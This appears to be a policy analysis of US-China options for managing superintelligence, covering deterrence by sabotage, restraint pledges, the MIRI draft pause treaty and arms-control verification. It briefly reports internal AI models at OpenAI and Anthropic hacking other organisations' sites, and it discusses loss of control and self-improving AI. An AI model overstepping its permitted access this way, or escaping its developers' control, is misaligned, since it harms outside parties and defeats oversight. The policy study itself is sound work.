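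The most drastic thing the country leading in AI could do is disable its rival's nuclear deterrent. It might hack the command network, destroy the weapons, or build a missile defense that stops whatever survives. James Fearon, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, suggests that a country can defend against this by cutting its command network off from all others, smuggling small nuclear devices into the attacker's territory instead of relying on missiles, and making some choices at random so that no machine can predict them. The attacker would also have to get an enormously complex operation right without testing it first.

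Disabling every warhead in a country's arsenal would be hard. Suppose, for illustration, that the country has 600 warheads and an attack has a 95% chance of disabling each one. About 30 would survive. For a 90% chance of disabling them all, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.98% per warhead. That rate applies only if each warhead survives or fails independently. One intrusion into the command network might disable hundreds at once, so the network needs protection even more than the weapons do.

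The country leading in AI could also try to undermine its rival's government without having to defeat its nuclear weapons. Fearon considers mass subversion a more likely effect of AGI than a disarming strike, though he expects it from individuals and small groups as well as states. Beijing has particular reason to worry, since Delaney counts the removal of the Communist Party as one way China could lose nearly all its power and notes that Washington has sometimes pursued regime change. Nuclear weapons are a poor deterrent against a covert influence campaign because the target may not know who is behind it and could hardly threaten nuclear war over propaganda.

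### Deterrence by sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang proposed that rivals deter each other from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any attempt. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A government that saw its rival racing for superintelligence might first issue warnings, then corrupt the rival's training runs by hacking, and finally bomb its data centers or the power plants that supply them. If both governments expected this, neither would try to race ahead.

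The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, but a country using MAIM threatens to attack before its rival's AI project succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program. MAIM works only if AI projects stay vulnerable, so its supporters want governments to build data centers far from cities and avoid drastic steps to harden them. They also want the two sides to discuss which projects would provoke sabotage and, eventually, to let each other check those projects.

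Hendrycks and Khoja see little use for promises. They say an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia. They regard a bid for total dominance as the aggressive act and sabotaging it as self-defense.

MAIM is partly a forecast and partly advice. Delaney tests the forecast by dividing it into steps, assuming that the United States leads. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that Chinese attacks would then delay the American project by at least six months, and a 60% chance that Washington would back down if they did. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three steps happen. The figures are personal judgments, but they show how a series of likely steps can be unlikely as a whole.

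### Would the threat work?

A government can't sabotage a project it hasn't noticed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that chips and data centers are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. In January 2025 DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model that had needed far less infrastructure than its American competitors. Washington might also make the opposite mistake, seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and concluding that it was pursuing superintelligence. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could happen too quickly for spies to detect in time, and that spying on a laboratory to monitor it looks much like spying to steal its secrets.

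Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, months or years pass between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act. Even with that time, a foreign government would have to know what the computers were being used for.

It is also doubtful that either government could carry out the threat. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, argue that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also question whether the threat would deter anyone, because a government would lose its project whether it stopped or was attacked, but if it continued, it might succeed before the attack came. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined government would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project down. They also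 think today's projects are easy targets, since the largest data centers cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to hide underground easily.

The saboteur might be deterred too. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If the United States automated its research gradually, each step might also seem too small to fight over.

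Hendrycks and Khoja think vague threats can still deter. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an attack on a power grid is plainly hostile, while companies train models every day.

MAIM also requires the fighting to stop at sabotage. Starting with minor cyberattacks would leave time to negotiate, but AI data centers are so closely tied to the economy and the armed forces that the victim might mistake a strike on them for a much wider attack. Each government might also strike early because it expected the other to. Rehman and colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that these dangers come from the race itself. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack even without a doctrine.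 But a doctrine would encourage armed forces to prepare the attacks and discourage companies from fully protecting their models. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies that would support MAIM. Weaker security would also make it easier for criminals to steal models, and Bessent wants a joint protocol to prevent such theft.

### Restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in RAND's series on the geopolitics of AGI, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, with years between some discoveries and their practical use. If so, no single moment would force a country to attack or submit. He worries more about separate dangers that build up along the way, such as an engineered pathogen or an AI-assisted attack on infrastructure, and bombing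 a rival's data centers would not remedy those.

Under the strategy Mazarr calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs to slow their progress. Washington would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others. It would watch Chinese AI closely, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and above all make its infrastructure and society harder to damage. Mazarr argues that peace in the Cold War came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, not from threats to strike first.

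Much of this would help even if the promise failed, because a well-protected power grid doesn't depend on trusting Beijing. Frelinger and Mueller would add ways to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. But Mazarr's aim of learning as much as possible about foreign AI programs conflicts with his aim of hiding and dispersing parts of the American one. If both countries hid parts of their programs, each would know less about the other and have more reason to fear a surprise. His strategy also depends heavily on AI progressing gradually. After a sudden breakthrough, a trailing country that had given up sabotage could rely only on its own defenses and the leading country's promise.

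### What American restraint would involve

Patell and Guest describe a strategy of restraint in which the United States, as the leader, would promise to avoid "trampling", their term for using a decisive advantage from superintelligence to threaten another country's survival. The United States could still build superintelligence and even gain such an advantage. It would not have to slow down, share its technology or stop competing in other ways.

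Such a promise could prevent a war even if Beijing did not trust Washington completely. A simplified version of Patell and Guest's model, with invented numbers, illustrates this. China would lose 40 from a preventive war and 100 from being trampled, so it attacks only if it puts the chance of being trampled above 40%. If Beijing is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and thinks there is a 50% chance that Washington would abuse it, China attacks. If Beijing still expects a 50% chance of abuse, but thinks there is only a 70% chance that such an advantage is possible and, if it is, a 70% chance that the United States will get it, the chance of being trampled is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 25%, and China holds back.

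When Beijing's fears are stronger, Washington has to make a sacrifice to be believed, and most sacrifices don't help. A government that planned to trample China would want to look harmless until it was ready, so it would make any sacrifice that an honest government would make. In the model, only a penalty for breaking the promise makes a difference, and it has to be at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain. Patell and Guest consider several ways to create such penalties, or to make trampling physically difficult.

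| Measure | How it could restrain Washington | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public promises and regular talks | Breaking a promise would damage its reputation | Voters might not mind, and a dominant country could ignore foreign opinion |
| Respect for sovereignty in AI models' written rules of behavior | Models would refuse to help trample another country | Refusals are unreliable, and officials could retrain the models |
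| Limits built into AI chips | Hardware would block certain dangerous capabilities | The technology may need years, and general research skills could still produce weapons |
| A stronger role for Congress | A president would face more scrutiny before a first strike | Presidents have often acted without Congress |
| American AI chips kept in another country | The host could seize or destroy them after a breach | The United States might retake them or no longer need them |
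| Weapons that fire only after an enemy attack | They would be useless for a first strike | Rivals would have to be sure that no other weapons existed |
| Automatic shutdown of key military systems after a first strike | Nobody would have to decide on the punishment | An enemy might trigger it with false evidence |

Existing US rules on Congress's role in the use of force fit AI badly. A president who uses force without congressional approval must generally report to Congress within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air campaign in Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the 60-day limit did not apply. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation on significant conflicts, but it defined them as combat operations involving members of the armed forces and lasting more than a week. That definition might exclude an attack by AI systems,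 which could involve no troops and be over in an hour.

Keeping chips abroad is more promising than it sounds, because American companies could still use them remotely. Losing the chips would also be a material penalty, so it would not depend on anyone's opinion of the United States. But an asset that is valuable today might be trivial to a country that superintelligence had made vastly richer. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the amount held abroad as the American economy grows. They admit that Washington is very unlikely to accept such measures now.

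Gestures of restraint can alarm a rival. For example, new American rules for AI-derived superweapons might lead China to think that such weapons were close. Patell and Guest conclude that if China were certain of an American advantage, reassuring it would take major policy effort and technical breakthroughs. They want governments to weigh restraint against other strategies and don't claim that it is the best one. The White House's talk of global dominance and CNAS's advice to rehearse stopping a Chinese AGI don't rule out American restraint, but they make it harder to believe.

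### Four possible promises

Patell and Guest mainly discuss what the United States could do alone, and Mazarr proposes only one specific promise between the United States and China. Their arguments suggest four promises the two countries could make to each other.

Each government could promise not to hack, jam or destroy the systems the other uses to control its nuclear weapons. This would help both, because a government that fears losing control of its weapons has a reason to use them early. The promise is compatible with MAIM, because a country could sabotage an AI project and leave nuclear command alone. It would also have to cover spying inside these networks, because the victim can't tell whether an intruder is reading messages or preparing to block them. Intelligence agencies would dislike that. The American military has also long had plans to attack an enemy's nuclear forces in a war,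 so Washington might accept only a promise that applies in peacetime, which would still forbid planting malicious software in advance.

**No use of AI to overthrow the other government.** Both governments endorsed respect for sovereignty in the UN Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, so this promise would extend an older rule. MAIM's supporters would doubt the promise, but it does not conflict with their strategy. The rule would be hard to word because Beijing treats much foreign criticism as subversion, and Washington would not agree to stop publishing news about China translated with AI's help. The two governments could instead forbid covert AI campaigns to remove leaders, falsify votes or incite a mutiny. Delaney suggests writing a similar rule into American models and having them block any successor that lacks it. Patell and Guest warn that a method for locking in good principles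 could also lock in bad ones and make a faulty system harder to correct.

A promise not to attack data centers would directly contradict MAIM. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which MAIM's proposers published in Time, urged Washington to make clear that a rival's destabilizing project would provoke retaliation. The promise would mainly benefit the leader. China would give up a way to stop an American breakthrough, while the United States would gain protection for the project China feared. Beijing would therefore probably want something in return, such as advance notice before an American company let AI systems run their own research without human direction. The two governments could also agree that the promise would lapse if either began such research in secret. That would preserve some of MAIM's deterrent effect, but each side would still have to detect the other's secret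 research. A ban on physical attacks alone would be the easiest version to accept, because governments already regard missile strikes on civilian data centers as extreme, whereas cyberattacks are common.

**A share in the benefits.** The leader would promise its rival some of the benefits of superintelligence, such as new medicines, access to its models or a percentage of the income. This is compatible with MAIM, and it would give the trailing country something to lose by starting a war. Miles Brundage, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, proposes early access to AI's commercial benefits as a reward for countries that follow safety rules. A percentage would work better than a fixed sum, which might become trivial as the leader grew richer. The sharing should also begin before anyone has a large lead, so that the rival can see whether the leader keeps its promise while the leader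 still needs its goodwill. Washington is currently doing the opposite by restricting China's access to chips and to the strongest American models.

The leading country could keep all four promises and still use its advantage to get its way on Taiwan, tariffs or disputed waters. That makes the promises easier to give but less reassuring to Beijing, because it regards Taiwan as part of China.

### Strong enough to break it

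Whether a dominant country would keep its promise depends partly on how much it would lose by breaking it. It therefore matters a great deal whether the country has what Delaney calls a decisive advantage, with which it would almost certainly win, or an overwhelming one, with which it would win almost unharmed.

Suppose American leaders would value dominating China at 10, and would lose 4 in trade and reputation by breaking their promise, so they would break it. Now suppose China kept enough nuclear weapons that an attack on it carried a 4% chance of losing American cities, which American leaders value at 200. That is an expected loss of 8, which would not be enough to stop them without a promise. With a promise, the total loss would be 12, and they would hold back. If the United States had an overwhelming advantage, the nuclear risk would disappear, leaving only the loss of 4, and American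 leaders would break the promise.

A promise can supplement a rival's ability to strike back, but it probably can't replace it. This is the best argument for putting nuclear command first, because a leading country that leaves its rival's deterrent intact gives the rival a reason to believe its other promises. China can also protect its deterrent without relying on American goodwill, by isolating its command network and keeping some missiles on submarines and trucks. Deterrence gives less support to the promise not to overthrow governments, because nuclear weapons do little to deter covert subversion.

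The promise may not have to last forever. Patell and Guest note that a trailing country might expect to catch up and so need reassurance only until then. But leaders can change before then. Americans will elect a new president in 2028, and a political commitment by Trump would not legally bind his successor.

If China took the lead, its promise would be harder to believe in some ways. Chinese leaders could break it without facing an independent legislature or a contested election, so Washington would look for physical evidence of restraint. China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first is a partial precedent. American officials have often doubted it, but for decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, which made a surprise attack harder and gave the pledge some credibility. A government might similarly keep its most capable AI models away from its military hacking units,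 but outsiders would find that much harder to check than where warheads are stored.

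## Should an agreement limit how fast superintelligence is built?

A government can keep its promises about superintelligence only if it controls the system. Some researchers doubt that anyone could, so they want the two countries to restrict building such systems as well as using them. Their most detailed proposal would cap new AI training below the level companies had already reached in 2025 and outlaw much AI research. The proposal follows fairly directly from their view of the danger, but neither government has shown any willingness to give up so much. If the countries instead agreed to wait for outside tests before AI systems build their own successors, they would give up less now, and the rule would matter most if progress suddenly sped up.

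### Why rules on use may come too late

A training process shapes a frontier model's behavior by adjusting billions or trillions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can say with certainty how the model will act in situations unlike its training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit, concludes that nobody can simply give such a model a chosen goal. If a superintelligence had aims of its own, Washington's promise not to use it against Beijing would be worthless, because Washington would not be directing it.

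Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so a rule that takes effect once a dangerous system exists may come too late. It would also need stricter policing, because inspectors would have to watch every computer that could run the system, whereas before it exists they mainly have to watch training.

Some evidence suggests that developers' control of their models is already imperfect. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had hacked other organizations' sites, according to the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Both companies paused training on their new models, strengthened their safeguards and then largely resumed training. Britain's AI Security Institute said in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work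 on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

None of this shows that a superintelligence would escape control. The two companies contained their models, and Anthropic hopes to use AI to work out how to keep stronger AI in line with human intentions. Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to help with this might be untrustworthy. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI outperformed people at every task.

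Even a small chance of permanently losing control of superintelligence could justify limiting how fast it is built, but only if researchers use the extra time well. A ban on large training runs might slow safety research too, since researchers would have only weaker models to study.

### The MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues published their draft agreement in November 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* followed in May 2026. The draft starts with the United States and China because a pause by one country would achieve little. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody else did, another country would probably reach the same point within a couple of years. The draft therefore allows other states to join, and those that refused would have trouble buying AI chips.

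An Executive Council, initially made up of the two governments, would set policy, and a technical body beneath it would do the daily work. The technical body's director could tighten the limits for 30 days in an emergency, but any lasting change would need the consent of both governments. Each government would therefore have a veto, apparently even over a finding that it had cheated. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would not have let countries veto their own punishment, so this draft may be easier to sign but harder to enforce.

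The draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations. The ceiling would be 10²³ for further training of models that predate the agreement. A run above 10²² would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list.

Within 120 days, each country would also have to place every cluster of more than 16 "H100-equivalents" in a declared facility under monitoring. The H100 is an Nvidia chip, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that many, but a single server rack of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips exceeds the threshold. Companies could keep running existing models such as those behind ChatGPT.

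The restrictions could last for decades, until researchers had a long record of solving safety problems. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence. As a last resort, the draft would let members use cyberattacks or military force against a facility developing superintelligence. That would write a version of MAIM's threat into an agreement, but the attacker would have to explain itself publicly, limit the damage and stop once the project stopped.

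### What 16 chips can do

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training rarely keeps chips fully busy, so suppose the cluster achieves 40% of its maximum. Its speed is then

16 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second

At that speed, 10²⁴ operations take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 50% use and less precise arithmetic, which roughly doubles the chip's speed.

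| Limit in the draft | What it triggers | Time on 16 H100s at 40% use | Time on the draft's assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | Reporting, approval and monitoring | 18 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ operations | Ban on further training of older models | 6 months | 10 weeks |
| 10²⁴ operations | Ban on any training run | 5 years | 2 years |

An unmonitored cluster of the largest permitted size is therefore too slow to be a practical way around the main ban, but fast enough to break the other two limits. In less than three weeks, its owner could pass 10²² operations without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues accept this because models trained on that scale have so far seemed harmless. A bigger weakness is that the owner could download a strong open-weight model from before the agreement and train it past the 10²³ limit within months. Most of the work of making that model capable would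 already be done. Scher and colleagues say the cluster limit might have to fall to eight chips, which would double the times in the table.

Small clusters could also work together. A hundred clusters of 16 chips each could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 18 days if they lost no efficiency by cooperating. The draft forbids owners from linking their clusters for this purpose. It also bans research into training methods that would work well across scattered chips.

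### Why the draft bans research too

Every number in the table becomes less reassuring as algorithms improve. The draft cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, an ability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years, and 16 chips could do the work in under seven months. In five years it would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations, which the same chips could complete in a week and which would be too few to require a report.

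The five-year figure is also misleading because a patient cheat wouldn't start at once. Someone who waited 18 months for better methods and then trained for 11 months would match the five-year run in about half the time. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself.

A compute limit without a research ban would therefore have to keep falling, until governments were monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but think it is necessary. Their draft would restrict research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making those chips. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or materials science, would remain legal. Each government would police its own researchers, of whom probably only thousands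 or tens of thousands have the relevant skills.

Governments have restricted research before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even in private work. But American courts have never settled whether that rule violates the constitutional right to free speech. AI research would be harder to restrict, because companies and universities around the world already know most of what a government would want to keep secret.

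One of the draft's assumptions quickly became outdated. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing models could not obviously do much to advance the creation of superintelligence, so companies could safely keep running them. By September 2026, according to the Center for American Progress, a leading laboratory had said that AI was already helping to automate the development of its successors. If permitted models can do prohibited research, inspectors would have to monitor what the models are working on, which Scher and colleagues expected to be much more invasive than monitoring training.

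### A trigger for testing

Officials can also use a compute threshold to decide which models to examine, without forbidding anyone to build them. The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, suggests a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, combined with abilities well beyond the previous state of the art. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, notes that South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework already use reference points near 10²⁶. A draft bill in the US Congress proposes a similar threshold.

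The bottom of this band is 100 times the threshold for the MIRI draft's ban. At 40% utilization, a company would need about 32,000 H100s to reach 10²⁶ operations in three months, so the trigger would affect only large developers. Chinese and American drafters have arrived at similar numbers, so this is also the compute rule the two governments could adopt most easily.

It would become outdated in the same way, though. At the rate of progress in the MIRI draft, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about a tenth of that in two years and no longer set off the trigger. The Strategic Foresight Group wants regular reviews for this reason. If a model had to meet both conditions, officials would not examine a dangerous one that took little computing. If either condition were enough, they would catch more such models but would have to measure abilities first.

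A test before release also does not prevent a model from causing harm inside the company. The models in the July incidents were internal ones. To catch such cases, developers would have to test during training and before giving a model internet access.

### What AI developers asked for

The open letter from AI company employees, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared in late July 2026. It had 1,224 signatures when Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted it, and the total later passed 1,300. According to Notebookcheck, the signers included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

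The letter says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It does not ask anyone to slow down yet or say what the tools would be.

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) compares the companies' difficulty to a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that all slow down, but none wants to slow down while its competitors continue. Anthropic said the world would benefit from having "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible, and OpenAI's Pachocki wrote in favor of coordinating to slow future development as needed, but neither company adopted a formal pause.

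The signatures are strong evidence that people who build these systems take the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that a workable mechanism exists, since the letter says the world lacks one.

The Center for American Progress suggested that the two governments begin by agreeing on what counts as a "genuine security threat" serious enough to justify slowing down. They would set up a working group of officials, scientists and companies to discuss how to do it. They would also publish their research on keeping AI under control, because neither country gains if the other builds a system it can't manage. This agenda wouldn't commit either government to a slowdown, but it would give them something more specific to negotiate than the letter does.

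### When AI builds its successors

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improve themselves, or build better successors, with little or no human direction. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. He wants countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI, and he hopes to conclude a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027.

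The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for the compact:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and intervene.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

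The British proposal contains no compute limit and no schedule for slowing down, but its first guardrail, taken literally, could be stricter than anything in the developers' letter. It would mean that nobody should build a more powerful system until someone can show that people could intervene in it, and Britain's own institute says that reliable proof is lacking. Governments will probably read the guardrail more loosely, as they have other promises of human control. Washington may also object to the forum, because Kratsios opposes global governance.

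Self-improvement is hard to define in an agreement because it happens gradually. AI already writes much of the code at leading laboratories, although people at Google DeepMind still steered or contributed to most code changes in October. A company could comply with a ban on AI research "without human direction" by having one engineer approve everything its AI systems proposed.

A fixed waiting period would avoid much of that problem. Neither the letter nor the British proposal suggests one, but it would fit both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company needs 12 months to build its next model, and each new model halves the time needed for the one after it. The second model then takes six months, and the sixth to tenth together take about three weeks. Now suppose outside experts get three months to test each model before the company may use it to build the next. This delays the second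 model by only three months, but the sixth to tenth together now take almost 16 months instead of three weeks.

Such a rule would slow progress most when progress was fastest, and better algorithms wouldn't weaken it as they weaken a compute limit. It would help only if the tests could find the dangers and both governments were willing to act on a bad result. Each government would also need to know that the other's companies weren't secretly using untested models, and such use is harder to detect than a large data center.

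### What each country would give up

The MIRI draft concedes that its proposed agreement would have large drawbacks. It would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. It could also give governments tools for repression, since officials would monitor computers and keep track of researchers.

The lost benefits would be greater than the exemptions suggest. Medical and scientific applications could continue, but many recent advances, including the November proofs of VP ≠ VNP, came from companies that build general-purpose models. About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ operations by 2025, according to MIRI, and the ban would rule out new models at even a tenth of that scale. Scher and colleagues answer that a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable in any other industry. Someone who puts the chance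 at one in 10,000, or doubts that delay would reduce it, could reasonably reject the agreement.

On repression, they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave its power with ten people or fewer. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers an unregulated race, but it is less convincing against a milder agreement that would require tests without tracking researchers.

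The hardest part of the draft for Washington to accept is probably that American companies could no longer widen their lead over China. Bessent said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). Under the draft, American companies would still keep their better existing models and could run more copies of them on their larger stock of chips.

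AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* replies that Washington can't indefinitely keep China from acquiring more computing power, or count on outspending it, because ten times the computing brings much less than ten times the performance. It concludes that the US lead would shrink anyway, so Washington should cooperate. This is persuasive if progress stays gradual. But if the first country to automate AI research could pull far ahead, even a temporary lead might be decisive, and the leader would have more reason to refuse an agreement.

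Beijing has the opposite worry, that a freeze would make its second place permanent. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says Chinese strategists are generally skeptical of agreements with a technologically superior partner, according to *MAD problem*, a magazine article on AI and arms control. Officials remember the "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century. A waiting period might be easier for Beijing to accept than a cap, because a Chinese company could still catch up while an American model was being tested.

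### Would either government agree?

Neither government has proposed slowing AI development. Bessent rejected the idea on 8 September, saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin calls that belief about China "complete BS" in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. No US administration has tested that belief by offering to slow down if China did.

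China's state broadcaster hinted at Beijing's terms in a post before the September talks. It called for distinguishing genuine security threats from technological competition, and it mentioned joint testing and possible regulation of capabilities that could cause serious harm. It also said Washington must first show that any rules would bind American companies. The Center for American Progress sees an opening in this, but the post included no offer to slow Chinese development.

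The US government has already delayed some American models. The June export controls took Fable and Mythos off the market for weeks, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). So the administration will hold back a product when it sees a security threat. But those decisions affected who could use finished models, and the companies could still build stronger ones.

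MIRI suggests that the two governments work toward its full draft in stages. They would first promise not to use AI against critical infrastructure and start tracking chips at home. They would then set up secure channels and notify each other before major training runs, and negotiate limits only later. The incident channel belongs to the second stage, although the two governments have not publicly made the promise in the first. Notice of large training runs would be a natural next request. It wouldn't slow anyone down, but it would reveal plans that companies in both countries prefer to keep secret.

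MIRI also points out that political will can appear suddenly, for example after a near miss. The July incidents helped put loss of control on the agenda for September, though they did not produce a limit. A worse accident might persuade both governments to slow down, or push them further apart if each blamed the other.

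## Which of these norms could be checked, and which would hold?

The norms most likely to hold are those that neither country would gain much by breaking, but several of these are almost impossible to check. For example, nobody outside a command bunker can see whether a person or a program assessed the last missile warning. A cap on AI training would be easier to check, because power records and satellites can reveal a large data center, and inspectors could probably catch the largest violations. But a government might gain so much by cheating that it would take the risk.

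### How much states want restraint

Lamberth and Scharre distinguish whether states want arms control from whether they can carry it out. States want to control a weapon when it seems cruel or destabilizing relative to its military value. They can do so if the rule is clear, few countries have to join, and each government can obey the rule and check that others do too. A US-China norm needs only two members, but it may be harder to obey than it sounds, since the US government could break a promise by accident if a company's model escaped.

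The best data for this account come from the political scientist James Morrow's study of breaches of the laws of war in 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991. A breach by one side almost always led to breaches by the other, and Morrow concluded that "unilateral restraint is rare". Lamberth and Scharre think a rule's legal status matters much less. In the First World War, Germany withdrew its saw-backed bayonet without any treaty requiring it, while armies used poison gas despite a binding ban. So the lack of legal force is probably not the main weakness in what Trump and Xi have agreed.

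Vagueness is a bigger weakness. States at war have complied better with complete bans than with rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances, so a promise that covers only "major" military actions may be kept less well than a complete ban. Morrow's finding also depends on breaches being visible. Soldiers usually notice when an enemy breaks the laws of war, but a government can't respond to a breach it doesn't detect.

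### Enough inspection, but not too much

A country could always prove its compliance with an agreement by letting inspectors go anywhere. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states seldom do this because inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see enough to help an attacker. A deal needs a level of inspection that satisfies one side without endangering the other, and sometimes no such level exists.

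In a simplified version of their model, a country that could arm in secret keeps the deal if

[*p* + *d*(1 − *p*)]*S* ≥ *pG* − *k*

Here *p* is the chance that a secret program succeeds in a given year, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects it if it hasn't succeeded. *S* is the largest reward the other side can offer for complying, *G* is the gain from a successful program, and *k* is the program's cost. The left side is a cheat's expected loss, since the reward ends once the new weapon appears or inspectors find the program, and the right side is the expected gain.

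With invented values of 0.1 for *p*, 10 for *S* and 1 for *k*, the deal holds without inspectors if success is worth 10. If success is worth 50, inspectors must be able to catch at least a third of secret programs, and if it is worth 100, at least eight-ninths. If the country will tolerate only enough inspection to catch half of secret programs, because more would expose its defenses, it can make the deal when success is worth 50 but not when it is worth 100.

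Coe and Vaynman test the idea on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Those arms races account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because the sites they wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Between the wars, governments limited battleships, which take years to build in open yards, but not aircraft. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how few weapons it had.

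The most useful precedent for AI is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it couldn't accept them at its own factories. The negotiators settled on less intrusive visits and a sensor at a missile plant that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones. A device that recorded how much computing a group of chips had done, but nothing about the model, would similarly let inspectors check compliance without learning secrets.

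The theory doesn't explain every failure, because good monitoring makes a deal possible but the governments involved still have to want one. Washington and Moscow never agreed to limit tests of multiple warheads, for example, even though the tests were easy to observe.

### Telling military from civilian

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how widely armies and economies use it. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, but that access reveals more secrets if the technology is widely used. The study covers 24 technologies in 29 episodes, because some changed category over time.

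| | Few uses | Used widely |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to identify** | 2 episodes, both with agreements | 16 episodes, all with agreements, though victors imposed three of them on defeated countries |
| **Military use hard to identify** | 6 episodes, 3 with agreements | 5 episodes, 1 with an agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". It contains cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology and modern space technology. The only agreement there is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone too, and call the obstacles to controlling it "insurmountable".

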